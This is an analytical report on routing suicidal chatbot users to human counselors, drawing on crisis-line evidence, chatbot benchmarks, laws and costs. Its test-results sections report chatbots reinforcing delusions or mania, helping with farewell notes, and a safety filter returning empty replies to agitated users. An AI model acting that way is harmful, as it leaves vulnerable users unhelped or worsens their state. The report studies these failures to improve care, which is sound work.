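Stated intent and timing are the best-supported reasons to answer a user first. In the Israeli chats, language about a specific plan and the intent to carry it out was the strongest sign of imminent danger. But ranking users this way depends on what they are willing to say, and NHS England warns clinicians not to take a denial of suicidal thoughts at face value. Users could also learn which words get them a counselor fastest.

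Ruth's case shows how much depends on the time limit used to define imminent risk. She wrote that she did not expect to be alive next week, which meets neither of Crisis Text Line's definitions. The earlier one required a plan to act within 24 hours, and the later one allows 48. Her remark that everyone would manage better without her wouldn't mark her as more urgent, because in the Israeli study phrases about being a burden were slightly more common in the less urgent chats. A sensible rule would put her behind someone with a plan for tonight but well ahead of someone with no plan.

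Age makes a large difference to long-term risk. Hart and colleagues report that among men aged 55 and over who go to English emergency departments after self-harm, 1,874 per 100,000 die by suicide in the following year, compared with 111 per 100,000 among women aged 15 to 24. They argue that giving both groups equal priority may amount to indirect discrimination against older people, who are already less likely to be referred to specialists. But these figures cover a whole year and are little help in judging which of two people is in danger tonight, so age would work better for choosing between users whose messages seem equally urgent. *Large language models for late-life depression* concludes that general-purpose models should not triage older users on their own, partly because a fluent, sympathetic answer can leave out important warnings.

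**Repeated flags** can reveal a crisis that is getting worse, as Adam Raine's rising weekly count did. California's AB 1988 requires a moderator only after a second alarming message, but many people in danger may not write twice. *Engagement with crisis text line among subgroups of users who reported suicidality* used 153,514 conversations from 122,909 people, so at least three quarters of the people appeared only once. Chatbot users probably return more often. A rise in one person's flags is more informative than the total, which favors people who write a lot, including the novelist whose death scenes set off a flag every evening.

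Giving priority to users with **no other support** would direct counselors to the people for whom they might make the most difference. ReachOut.com, a support forum, already uses a version of this rule. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes the forum's software, which marks each message green, amber, red or crisis. Moderators answer red and crisis messages as soon as possible, but wait a while on amber messages to see whether other members reply. A chatbot company could give priority to users who have nobody to call. It should not lower users' priority for naming a trusted contact, because that would discourage them from naming one. Loneliness was only a weak sign of imminent danger in the Israeli chats, so lack of support, like age, should rank below stated intent.

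**First come, first served** is easy to explain and needs no software to assess users. Neville cites an Australian survey in which about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service that relied on automation. When counselors answer within seconds, ranking users gains little, and a service might reasonably skip it. But first come, first served is hard to defend when people wait for hours or many give up, because a user with a suicide plan for tonight is then no more likely to be answered than one who wants to talk about a bad week. Among equally urgent users, it is still a fair way to choose who goes next.

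**Random selection** of users for a small share of conversations would show how often the ranking misses people in danger. If counselors speak only to the users ranked highest, nobody learns which of the others were in danger. Suppose counselors take 90,000 ChatGPT users a week and reserve 2% of those conversations, or 1,800, for people chosen at random from the 1.71 million whom the software ranked lower. If they find 18 who needed urgent help, the company can estimate that it is missing about 17,000 such people a week, with a plausible range of 10,000 to 27,000. The estimate would still be imperfect because the sample would exclude users who decline to talk.

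Those 1,800 conversations would displace the 1,800 people ranked as the least urgent of the 90,000 who would otherwise get a counselor. That is a real drawback, but without the sample the company would have no good way to discover that its ranking was wrong.

### When the errors fall on some groups more than others

A ranking can be accurate on average and still work poorly for some groups. A 2021 study led by Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente examined two models that predicted suicide after outpatient visits, MDedge reported. One had a sensitivity of 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 3% for Black patients.

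In an overloaded queue, a gap that large could leave some people worse off than no ranking at all. If software with those error rates ranked the urgent users in the example with 300 arrivals an hour, about 21% of urgent White users and 35% of urgent Black users would leave unanswered. If counselors answered in order of arrival, 33% of each group would. Coley's models used health records, not chat messages, so a chatbot's gaps may be smaller or affect different groups, and the company has to measure them.

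A keyword list written for one language doesn't work in another, and Crisis Text Line asked how its model would handle culturally specific phrases when the service expanded abroad. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* tested models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline. The main Arabic model found 66.7% of high-risk calls, while the main English model, given machine translations of the same calls, found 88.9%.

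The test is only weak evidence for translating first because it included just 18 high-risk calls. The Arabic model found 12 and the English model found 16, a difference of four calls. The two results also came from different underlying models. The researchers dropped 29 transcripts because their translations were incomplete or badly formed, and in a live service those callers would still have been waiting.

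Test samples can leave out entire groups. Thomas and colleagues compared a language model with four experts on 100 cases from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people, and included only girls and young women. This was reasonable, since more than 85% of the service's contacts were female and boys may express suicidal thoughts differently. But because of that possible difference, a company couldn't rely on the results to rank boys.

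A random sample of lower-ranked users can also show which groups' urgent messages the software keeps ranking too low, if the company draws enough people from each language and age group. A sample of 1,800 that matched ChatGPT's overall mix of users might include only a handful of speakers of a less common language. Sampling several hundred people from each group would solve this problem but take more counselor time.

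## Whether a human helps more than the chatbot

A user ranked too low to reach a counselor still has the chatbot, so what they lose depends on how much more a counselor would have helped. Crisis lines have asked callers how they felt afterward, but they can't leave other callers unanswered for comparison. Researchers can test chatbots as often as they like, but mostly on invented users.

### What callers report

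*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) studied people who called the American line shortly before it became 988 and whom its counselors assessed as suicidal. Interviewers spoke with 437 adults about two weeks after their calls, which took place between April 2020 and August 2021 (Psychiatric News, 2025). About 98% said that calling had helped, and 88% said that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts (Pew Charitable Trusts, *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities*, 2026).

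These percentages probably overstate how much the service helped. Everyone interviewed was alive, reachable and willing to discuss the call, and callers who had hung up in anger were less likely to agree to an interview. Callers also can't know what they would have done without the call. Many suicidal crises pass within hours, so some callers may credit the counselor with a change that would have happened anyway.

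Typed conversations, which are closer to chatbot use, received lower ratings. Gould describes an evaluation of the Lifeline's chat service that linked surveys from before and after each chat. Two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped, and nearly half said they felt less suicidal. The gap between two-thirds and 98% may have little to do with typing, because the two studies surveyed different people at different times.

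In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 83% of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Counselors thought the user felt better in only 56% of the 4,573 conversations they rated, but they were unsure about a third of the conversations and saw an improvement in 85% of the rest. If the unsure conversations resembled the others, users and counselors agree. If most users in the unsure conversations felt no better, the survey makes the service look much more effective than it was.

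Callers who feel better after a call may still be in danger. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 2,000 young people whom a Chinese hotline had assessed as being at high risk. Of the 1,656 the researchers reached, 278 (16.8%) had carried out a suicidal act within 12 months. Those they couldn't reach had more often reported strong suicidal intent. The share among all 2,000 could be anywhere from 14% to 31%. These figures don't show that the hotline failed, because nobody knows how many callers would have carried out a suicidal act without the call.

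Some of a counselor's value may come from follow-up after the call. In an earlier study by Gould's team, 80% of the suicidal callers interviewed believed a counselor's follow-up calls had stopped them from killing themselves. Getting callers into treatment is harder. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a 2020 review, describes a study of 654 callers whom counselors had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 42% had followed through. The figure was 77% for people already in treatment and 26% for everyone else.

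### Why there is no unanswered group

To measure the effect of counseling directly, researchers would have to randomly connect some suicidal callers to a counselor and turn others away, which no ethics committee should approve. The 2020 review found only two randomized trials of crisis lines. Only one, by Mishara and colleagues, measured effects beyond the call, and it compared four suicide prevention programs with one another.

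*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* compares counselors with and without extra training in motivational interviewing, a technique for drawing out a person's own reasons to change. The trial was controlled but not randomized. Users felt less suicidal and less of a burden after their chats, but those whose counselors had the extra training did no better than the rest. The training was short and may not have changed the conversations enough. Because both groups talked to counselors, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from counseling.

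*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone lines in places as different as Taiwan, Lebanon and Britain, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls. That consistency makes it likely that callers do feel better, but comparing distress before and after a call can't separate the counselor's effect from a crisis ending on its own.

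Suicide prevention programs, including crisis lines, often lack proof from trials. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* reviewed several recent large randomized trials of programs for young people, and none of the programs reduced suicidal thoughts or attempts. Requiring trial evidence of fewer attempts before paying for counselors would set a standard that rules out much of suicide prevention.

### Suicide deaths since 988 began

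Two studies published in 2026 looked for an effect on deaths instead, and they reached different conclusions.

Patel, Liu and Jena projected that 39,901 Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and the end of 2024 if earlier trends had continued. The recorded number was 35,529, or 11% lower, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). They also compared the ten states where answered calls rose most with the ten where they rose least.

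| | Answered calls per month, before and after | Change in calls | Suicide deaths at ages 15 to 34, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states with the largest rise | 32,635 to 80,338 | +146% | −18.2% |
| Ten states with the smallest rise | 39,835 to 49,226 | +24% | −10.6% |

Several checks supported a link with 988. Deaths fell less among people over 65, who use the line less. There was no similar fall among young people in England, which launched no such line. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the baseline.

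The table also shows that deaths fell by more than a tenth even where calls had hardly increased. A straight line through the two groups implies a fall of about 9% in a state with no increase in calls. A line through two points is very crude, but it suggests that answered calls explain only part of the fall. Publicity for 988 may also have helped people who never called.

Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, pointed out in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that states with more 988 use may also be investing more in other suicide prevention. AJMC reported that suicide deaths were 4.5% lower than expected even among people aged 65 or older, which also suggests that something besides 988 contributed.

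In *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026) tested whether answering more hotline calls prevents suicides. Before 988, some states were short of counselors and failed to answer many of the calls routed to them. The new funding helped those states most, and they began to answer more calls themselves. The researchers found no larger fall in suicides there than in other states, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term effect.

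Both results could be right. If an easier-to-remember number helped every state equally, for example, the benefit would show up in a national trend but not in a comparison between states. Some of the calls that a state used to miss also probably reached a counselor elsewhere, so Hansen and colleagues may mostly have measured the benefit of a local counselor over a distant one. Their study is still the more relevant one for a chatbot company, because it is about what happens when a service adds capacity. But it doesn't justify promising that more counselors would mean fewer deaths within a year or two.

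### How chatbots do in tests

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Software graded the conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, so the remaining 9% does not measure how often it fails in ordinary use. In a separate comparison of 630 answers, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's May 2026 update gave relative improvements but no new figure comparable to the 91%.

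*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test and the most detailed outside one. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations. Each conversation has a weighted checklist of about ten things that a good final reply should do. If a checklist has items weighted 20, 10 and 10, a reply that misses one of the lighter items scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. Three AI models decide by majority whether a reply meets each item, and they agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

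The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88%, and the median model scored 71%. Nearly all avoided harmful content and moralizing. They did much worse at calming the situation, where the median model met 46% of the weighted items.

In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one item about resources, such as the particular service or safety step that the clinician wanted. Missing an item rarely meant offering no help. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 77% named a crisis line or emergency service, and only 5.5% offered no way to reach a person. That 5.5% amounts to about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis.

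The models did no better as the danger increased, with average scores about the same whether the user was planning self-harm or already acting. One model's safety filter blocked replies more often when the danger was lower. It returned an empty reply in 34% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in under 1% of those about planning suicide.

Most of these failures look correctable. Rein and colleagues later showed models a reply that met an item their own reply had missed. The models usually recognized that it met the item, but still preferred their own reply. They therefore seem able to identify what clinicians want, and a company could try to train them to prefer it.

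Clinicians found a similar weakness in older models. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, they rated GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 on five aspects of safety, and 24% of the ratings were "high potential for harm". The chatbots almost always noticed the risk, but nearly half of the "high potential for harm" ratings were given because the chatbot never clearly asked whether the user was suicidal or safe. Crisis Text Line's counselors, by contrast, ask about suicidal thoughts first.

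Newer models are safer in obvious crises. Transluce, a research organization that evaluates AI models, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Tests from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often today's chatbots make the same mistakes.

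### Long conversations and quiet signs

Ruth, the bookkeeper, first asked for help with a letter to her landlord. If she now asks for help with a letter to her sister, a chatbot may treat it as another writing task. Transluce found that recent models still sometimes helped with farewell notes, and would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

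Other tests found that chatbots struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or the conversation was long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble with risk that appeared indirectly or built up gradually. In Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), four chatbots answered clear single messages well but did much worse in long conversations with testers posing as teenagers.

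*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of 810 simulated conversations in which the chatbots' concerning behavior tended to accumulate. Reassuring replies that might be harmless alone could together strengthen a user's symptoms. This happened most with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, though some conversations recovered.

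OpenAI has reported better results, estimating in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. But at least part of that test used requests for self-harm instructions, and a model can refuse those consistently and still miss a user's understated goodbye.

DistressBench doesn't show how quickly chatbots get worse as a conversation goes on. Conversations with several user messages scored 69%, compared with 74% for single messages, but most had only three messages, and they may have been harder cases. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small model misbehave and recorded a violation in 18. That test can't show how often violations occur with ordinary users, but three messages are also too few to represent Ruth's evening.

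### Comparing like with like

The 98% of callers who said the Lifeline had helped can't be compared directly with the best model's 88%, which is a share of a checklist rather than of people. A chatbot company could get a figure comparable to the Lifeline's by interviewing consenting users two weeks after a suicidal conversation and asking the questions that Gould's interviewers asked. Both surveys would have the same flaws, so the difference between their results would mean more than either percentage alone, provided the two groups had been in similar danger.

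DistressBench comes close to a direct comparison, because clinicians also produced a model answer for every case, and these answers scored 98.7%. But the clinicians could see the checklist, and most of their answers began as AI drafts. A counselor who handled the same cases during a night shift would presumably score lower.

A fairer test would give working counselors and chatbots the same messages, without the checklist, and have clinicians score the replies without knowing who wrote them. Differences in length would make the replies hard to compare. The median model's typical reply was 320 words long, and the top-ranked model's was 747. Within a case, longer replies tended to score higher, and a simple adjustment for length moved the top-ranked model from first place to seventh. A counselor who wrote two kind sentences and a good question would score badly on a checklist, although Ruth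 might prefer that reply to a page of advice.

The counselor would also get too little credit for asking "Are you safe right now?", because in DistressBench the user's next message is the same whatever the reply. A real person may answer, and much of a counselor's skill lies in how they use that answer. A better test would use actors or well-designed simulated users who respond to what they read. Even then, it would miss what Jennifer Lockman thinks matters most, that a real person has given up time to listen.

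Studies of therapy chatbots are also about a different question. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues) reports on a pilot of a chatbot for depression and anxiety. Someone who uses such an app over several weeks may have little in common with someone who plans to attempt suicide tonight. If a therapy trial excluded people at acute risk, its safety record comes from the people least likely to need a handoff, so readers should check for this before applying its results to flagged users.

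Such trials could still matter to far more people. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) estimates that about 160 million people a week turn to ChatGPT for psychological help. If a chatbot eased some of their depression early, fewer might reach a crisis, but tests of crisis replies can't detect that benefit. Chatbots also reach people whom counselors don't. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

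Chatbots do worst at calming a person down, asking directly about suicide and following a long conversation, so the case for a counselor is strongest for users who need that help. It is weaker for users who need only a kind reply and a phone number, which current chatbots usually provide.

### Chatbots that work alongside counselors

A company can use both a chatbot and a counselor. If Ruth accepts a counselor and has to wait ten minutes, the chatbot can keep exchanging messages with her. At one message a minute, that exchange would be about as long as Mpathic's role plays, so the weaknesses found in them apply, but it would be much shorter than the eighty minutes she has already spent.

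While Ruth waits, the chatbot could start a safety plan, a list of steps and people she can turn to if the thoughts return. Two-thirds of the callers in Gould's study made a plan with their counselor, and they were more likely than the others to say the call had helped and had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plan may not be the cause, because calmer callers may find it easier to make one. Still, if half the plan were already written when the counselor joined, the counselor could spend the time checking whether it would work.

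Software could draft the counselor's record of the conversation. If notes take five minutes of a 30-minute contact and a draft cuts that to two, each contact takes 27 minutes, and a service handling 1.8 million contacts a week needs 32,400 full-time counselors instead of 36,000. The saving disappears if counselors spend those three minutes checking and correcting the draft. A service should therefore time whole contacts before and after it introduces the tool, and check a sample of notes for missing plans or invented statements.

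Suggested replies could slow counselors down. At 250 words a minute, a 320-word suggestion takes 77 seconds to read, so 20 of them would take 26 minutes of a half-hour conversation. Suggestions would have to be a sentence or two long. A counselor who learned to accept them without thinking would also reproduce the chatbot's tendencies, including its tendency to avoid asking whether someone is suicidal.

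Models seem better suited to checking counselors' replies than to writing them, because they could usually recognize a reply that met a clinician's requirement even when they hadn't written one. Software could remind a counselor who had not yet asked about a suicide plan, and help supervisors choose which conversations to read. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four AI judges found 77% to 85% of the aspects that clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. If a service had 50 serious lapses in 1,000 conversations and software did as well there, it would find about 40 of them. A supervisor who read 50 conversations at random would find two or three. However, those judges assessed chatbots, so a service would need to test them on its own staff's conversations before using them.

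New counselors could practice on simulated callers at any hour without risk to anyone. In the same study, clinicians rated the simulated users' situations as mostly realistic but their writing as only somewhat realistic. They also often saw less danger in a user than the designers had intended. A trainee who practiced only with software might learn to expect clearer, tidier messages than real people send. As the trial of motivational interviewing showed, a service can also improve its training without measurably helping the people who contact it.

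### What a trial could ethically test

A trial must not withhold an available counselor from a suicidal person. But where there are too few counselors, people already wait, and researchers can study those waits without making them longer.

The simplest trial would change only what happens in the queue. Everyone would see a helpline number and get a counselor in the usual order. A random half would talk with a chatbot while they waited, and the other half would get whatever the service normally shows. Researchers would compare how many people stayed in the queue, how distressed they were when the counselor joined, and how long the conversation with the counselor took.

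A second trial could compare seeing a counselor immediately with using the chatbot immediately and seeing a counselor the next day. Suppose 5,000 users a week want a counselor but a company can connect only 1,000 of them immediately. It could hold a lottery among users with equally urgent needs, and the other 4,000 would get the chatbot and a call from a counselor the next day. This is fair only if the company really can't connect more users immediately and everyone gets at least as much help as they would have without the trial. Anyone planning to harm themselves that night would skip the lottery and go straight to a counselor, as would anyone whose risk rose while they waited. Participants could still call a crisis line at any time, and an independent committee would need the power to stop the trial.

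Consent is harder, because a person in crisis may be unable to weigh a study's terms. A company could ask users for consent in advance, for instance when they name a trusted contact. That would leave out people who never plan for a crisis, so the results might not apply to them.

The number of participants depends on the outcome. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is about

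7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who have the outcome. If 16.8% of one group carry out a suicidal act within a year, as in the Chinese study, and an immediate counselor lowers this by a fifth in the other, to 13.4%, the trial needs about 1,800 people in each group. It needs about 2,150 if it loses the same share of participants as the Chinese study did. If 0.2% of participants would otherwise die by suicide within a year, the trial needs about 176,000 people in each group to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths.

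Researchers should randomize only people who have said they want a counselor. If they offered a counselor to half of all flagged users and only 5% accepted, the same benefit to those who accepted would be averaged over everyone offered one, and the trial would need about 770,000 people in each group instead of 1,800.

The trial could also find "no difference" even if the chatbot group had up to one-seventh more suicidal acts, because the margin of error with 1,800 people in each group is about 2.4 percentage points. The company and its critics would have to agree before the trial on how large a difference they could accept, because afterward each side would have a reason to choose a number that favored it.

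## Who must provide human help, and who pays

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for such trials. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve American states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026. All twelve require companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis service but leave others to employ the counselors who answer.

### What California and New York require

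The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) lets a company offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must show a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

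Under this law, Ruth, the bookkeeper, should see a helpline notice. Nobody at the company has to read her messages or find out whether she called.

New York has a similar law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). A company must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's suicidal thoughts, and must refer the user to 988 or another crisis service when it detects them. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

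In California, anyone injured by a violation of the state's law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

The laws are less clear about which chatbots they cover. California's definition includes any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, unless the company uses it only for something like customer service. New York's covers systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Singer and Sheehan (2026) find in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that both definitions leave some doubt about whether they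 cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for company.

Georgia's and Washington's laws also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut's and Rhode Island's also cover threats to other people. Washington's law takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

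California went further on children's safety in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills (LAist, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). The package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). A session limit can end a harmful conversation, but it doesn't give the user anyone else to talk to.

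### Proposals to require a person

California's AB 1988 would require a human moderator to review a user's messages after the user sends a second alarming one. According to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the moderator would have to record the reasons for each decision, but the company would write the policy the moderator follows. That policy could allow the moderator to restart the chatbot, cancel the account or notify the authorities.

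The bill's fiscal analysis covers only the state's costs. It lists negligible costs for the health department and unknown costs for the courts, where each hour of courtroom time costs about $1,000. It gives no estimate for the moderators or for the additional people who might contact 988.

China came closer to requiring a counselor. A draft regulation from December 2025 said a person must take over the conversation if a user clearly brought up self-harm. Singer and Sheehan call this "striking and logistically complicated". They cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse.

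The final version, which took effect on July 15, 2026, dropped the takeover requirement. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) explains that the government removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. Article 13 now requires companies to intervene when a user is clearly in danger, for instance by offering help, and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires companies to ask users for such a contact, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

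This could reach many more people than OpenAI's opt-in Trusted Contact, but it removes the choice that makes Trusted Contact acceptable to many people who value consent. Article 13 also doesn't require an employee to check a flag before the company alerts a relative. At the error rates in the earlier worked example, about four in five unchecked alerts would be wrong, so a careful company would hire reviewers anyway.

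The Chinese rules apply only to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, so work assistants and question-answering tools are exempt. The largest fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That is less than half the $70,000 annual pay assumed below for one counselor. Regulators can also shut the service down, which is a bigger threat to a company than the fine.

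### What California's reports will count

From July 1, 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and state how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data, which must not identify any users.

The number of notices will be a poor measure of the number of people in danger. Suppose three companies each have 100,000 suicidal users in a year. The first shows each of them one notice and reports 100,000. The second repeats the notice after every alarming message, an average of five times per user, and reports 500,000. The third misses half of its suicidal users, shows the others one notice each and reports 50,000. A reader might conclude that the third company had the fewest users in crisis, when it was the worst at finding them.

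The total also includes false alarms. If ChatGPT shows a crisis notice to someone who asked about ADHD, as it did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, that notice counts the same as one shown to Ruth. The reports won't show how many people clicked on a notice or reached a counselor. The law doesn't specify whether a company should count only the notices it shows to Californians.

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final law still requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but companies don't have to report what they measure.

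The first reports will cover 2026 and arrive at least six months after the year ends, too late to help a crisis center plan its shifts. They could still show trends within one company if it also disclosed any changes to when it shows the notice. The two most useful additional figures for the office to request would be the number of different users who saw a notice and the number who clicked on it.

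### Who pays when a user calls

A chatbot company can show a helpline notice for almost nothing. If the user calls, the crisis line has to pay for the counselor.

In the United States, much of that money is public. GAO reports that by July 2025, the federal government had supported 988's capacity to answer by awarding $635.7 million to the organization that runs the network, and $151.0 million and $354.7 million to states and territories in two rounds. States combine this money with their own budgets and Medicaid payments. Some also charge a fee on telephone service, including three of the 11 states and territories whose officials GAO interviewed. Some centers also receive private funding or use volunteers.

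The two larger awards ran only until September 29, 2026. A center that hires permanent counselors with temporary money depends on the government to renew it. The network's administrator told GAO that states might not have enough to meet rising demand even with their existing federal funds.

GAO doesn't give a cost per contact, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The three awards total $1.14 billion, or about $60 for each of the 19.1 million contacts from July 2022 to September 2025. This leaves out state and private money, so the full cost could be higher. But the awards also paid for setting up and improving the network, so an additional call might cost less than $60.

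The earlier example assumed that 180,000 of the ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal intent each week are American. If 5% of them contacted 988, the cost would be about $28 million a year at $60 per contact. If all of them did, it would be about $560 million. A company that made its referrals more persuasive would therefore help more people but increase the cost to taxpayers and donors.

Some crisis services want the referrals anyway. Lines for Life, which championed Oregon's chatbot law, runs a service where teenagers in crisis can reach trained peers by phone, text or chat.

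There is no good public measure of how many contacts chatbots already cause. Officials told GAO that 988's volume had risen for reasons including advertising, a shorter survey before chats, seasonal patterns, natural disasters and high-profile suicides. GAO did not list chatbots, but it interviewed state officials between June and August 2025, mostly before the Raine lawsuit drew attention to the subject. Calls in June 2026 were only slightly above their September 2025 level, so chatbots don't seem to have caused a surge. They could still have sent more people to the text and chat services.

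Crisis lines could ask a sample of people what led them to make contact. A chatbot company could also use a special link that lets the crisis line see where a chat came from without revealing who the user is.

It isn't clear whether any AI company pays crisis lines for the contacts it sends them. The California and New York laws don't require such payments.

### What the counselors would cost

The earlier staffing estimates ranged from 1,800 full-time counselors, if 5% of the 1.8 million users accept a counselor, to 36,000, if everyone does. At an assumed $70,000 a year per counselor, including benefits, the total would be between $126 million and $2.5 billion a year.

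The table adds 50% to salaries for the supervisors, training, software and workspace that counselors need, then divides the total by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Both the salaries and the 50% are assumptions.

| What the company provides | Full-time staff | Pay per year | Pay and overhead per year | Total per weekly user per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review for the 5% of flagged users who have a contact to alert | 180 | $13 million | $19 million | 2 cents |
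| A counselor for the 5% who accept one | 1,800 | $126 million | $189 million | 16 cents |
| A three-minute review for all 1.8 million | 3,600 | $252 million | $378 million | 32 cents |
| A counselor for all 1.8 million | 36,000 | $2.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.15 |
| A counselor for all 7.6 million flags, at 99.5% specificity | 152,000 | $10.6 billion | $16 billion | $13.30 |

With overhead, a half-hour contact costs about $40. That is below the rough federal figure of $60 for 988, so the table may be too optimistic. At $60 each, one contact a week for each of the 1.8 million users would cost $5.6 billion a year.

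Pay could also rise if a company tried to hire quickly. Paying each of 36,000 counselors an extra $10,000 a year would add $360 million to annual costs, before overhead. Hiring in countries with lower wages would reduce the cost, if the counselors spoke the users' languages and local rules allowed it.

Paying 36,000 counselors would cost more than twice the total of the three federal awards to 988, which covered about four years. Although the counselors would serve people worldwide and 988 serves only the United States, the comparison shows why a government would struggle to cover the cost without new revenue.

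A large AI company could more easily afford the counselors. For a company with revenue of $30 billion a year (a round number for illustration), 1,800 counselors would cost 0.6% of revenue and 36,000 would cost almost 13%. Stacey Freedenthal's claim that the salaries would be negligible is therefore reasonable if few users accept a counselor, but not if the company has to provide one for everybody it flags.

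The cheapest option in the table resembles what OpenAI does now, and its low cost depends partly on unpaid parents and friends.

### Ways to pay

A company could pay crisis lines a fee for each referral, which seems fair because companies that send more people would pay more. But if the fee applied to every notice, a company could save money by raising the threshold for a flag. At $2 a notice, 1.8 million notices a week would cost $187 million a year. Showing a third fewer would save $62 million, and California's reports would show only that the number of notices had fallen.

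If companies paid only for contacts that a counselor answers, they would save nothing by hiding notices that users would ignore anyway. But a company would pay more if it made its referrals more effective. For example, an automated exchange like the one tested on Koko might lead about 21,000 more ChatGPT users a week to contact a crisis line. A $40 fee for each would cost OpenAI another $44 million a year.

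Lawsuits create the opposite incentive. If 5% of users who see a notice make contact, a $40 fee per contact comes to $2 per notice. If a court awarded $1,000 whenever a missing notice led to an injury, the company would save money by showing the notice whenever omitting it carried more than a one in 500 chance of having to pay. When a user dies, damages could be far larger, and even a very small risk of losing in court would outweigh the fee. But the incentive works only if families can discover that the company failed to show a notice.

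A **levy** based on a company's users or revenue would avoid the incentive to flag less, because the bill wouldn't depend on the number of flags. State telephone fees for 988 are a precedent. A levy of 16 cents a year per weekly user would pay for the 1,800 counselors in the table. However, the company would have no financial reason to reduce false alarms, which could fill the lines with people who don't need a counselor. A levy in one country also wouldn't pay for crisis lines elsewhere unless the law sent some of the money abroad.

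**Contracts for reserved capacity** would pay a crisis line to keep a certain number of counselors available, even when nobody called. For example, a service that keeps 268 counselors busy on average needs about 16 more on shift to answer quickly. Filling those 16 places around the clock takes about 110 full-time employees and costs $11.6 million a year, including overhead. If the contract paid only for minutes of conversation, the crisis line would have to cover that cost itself.

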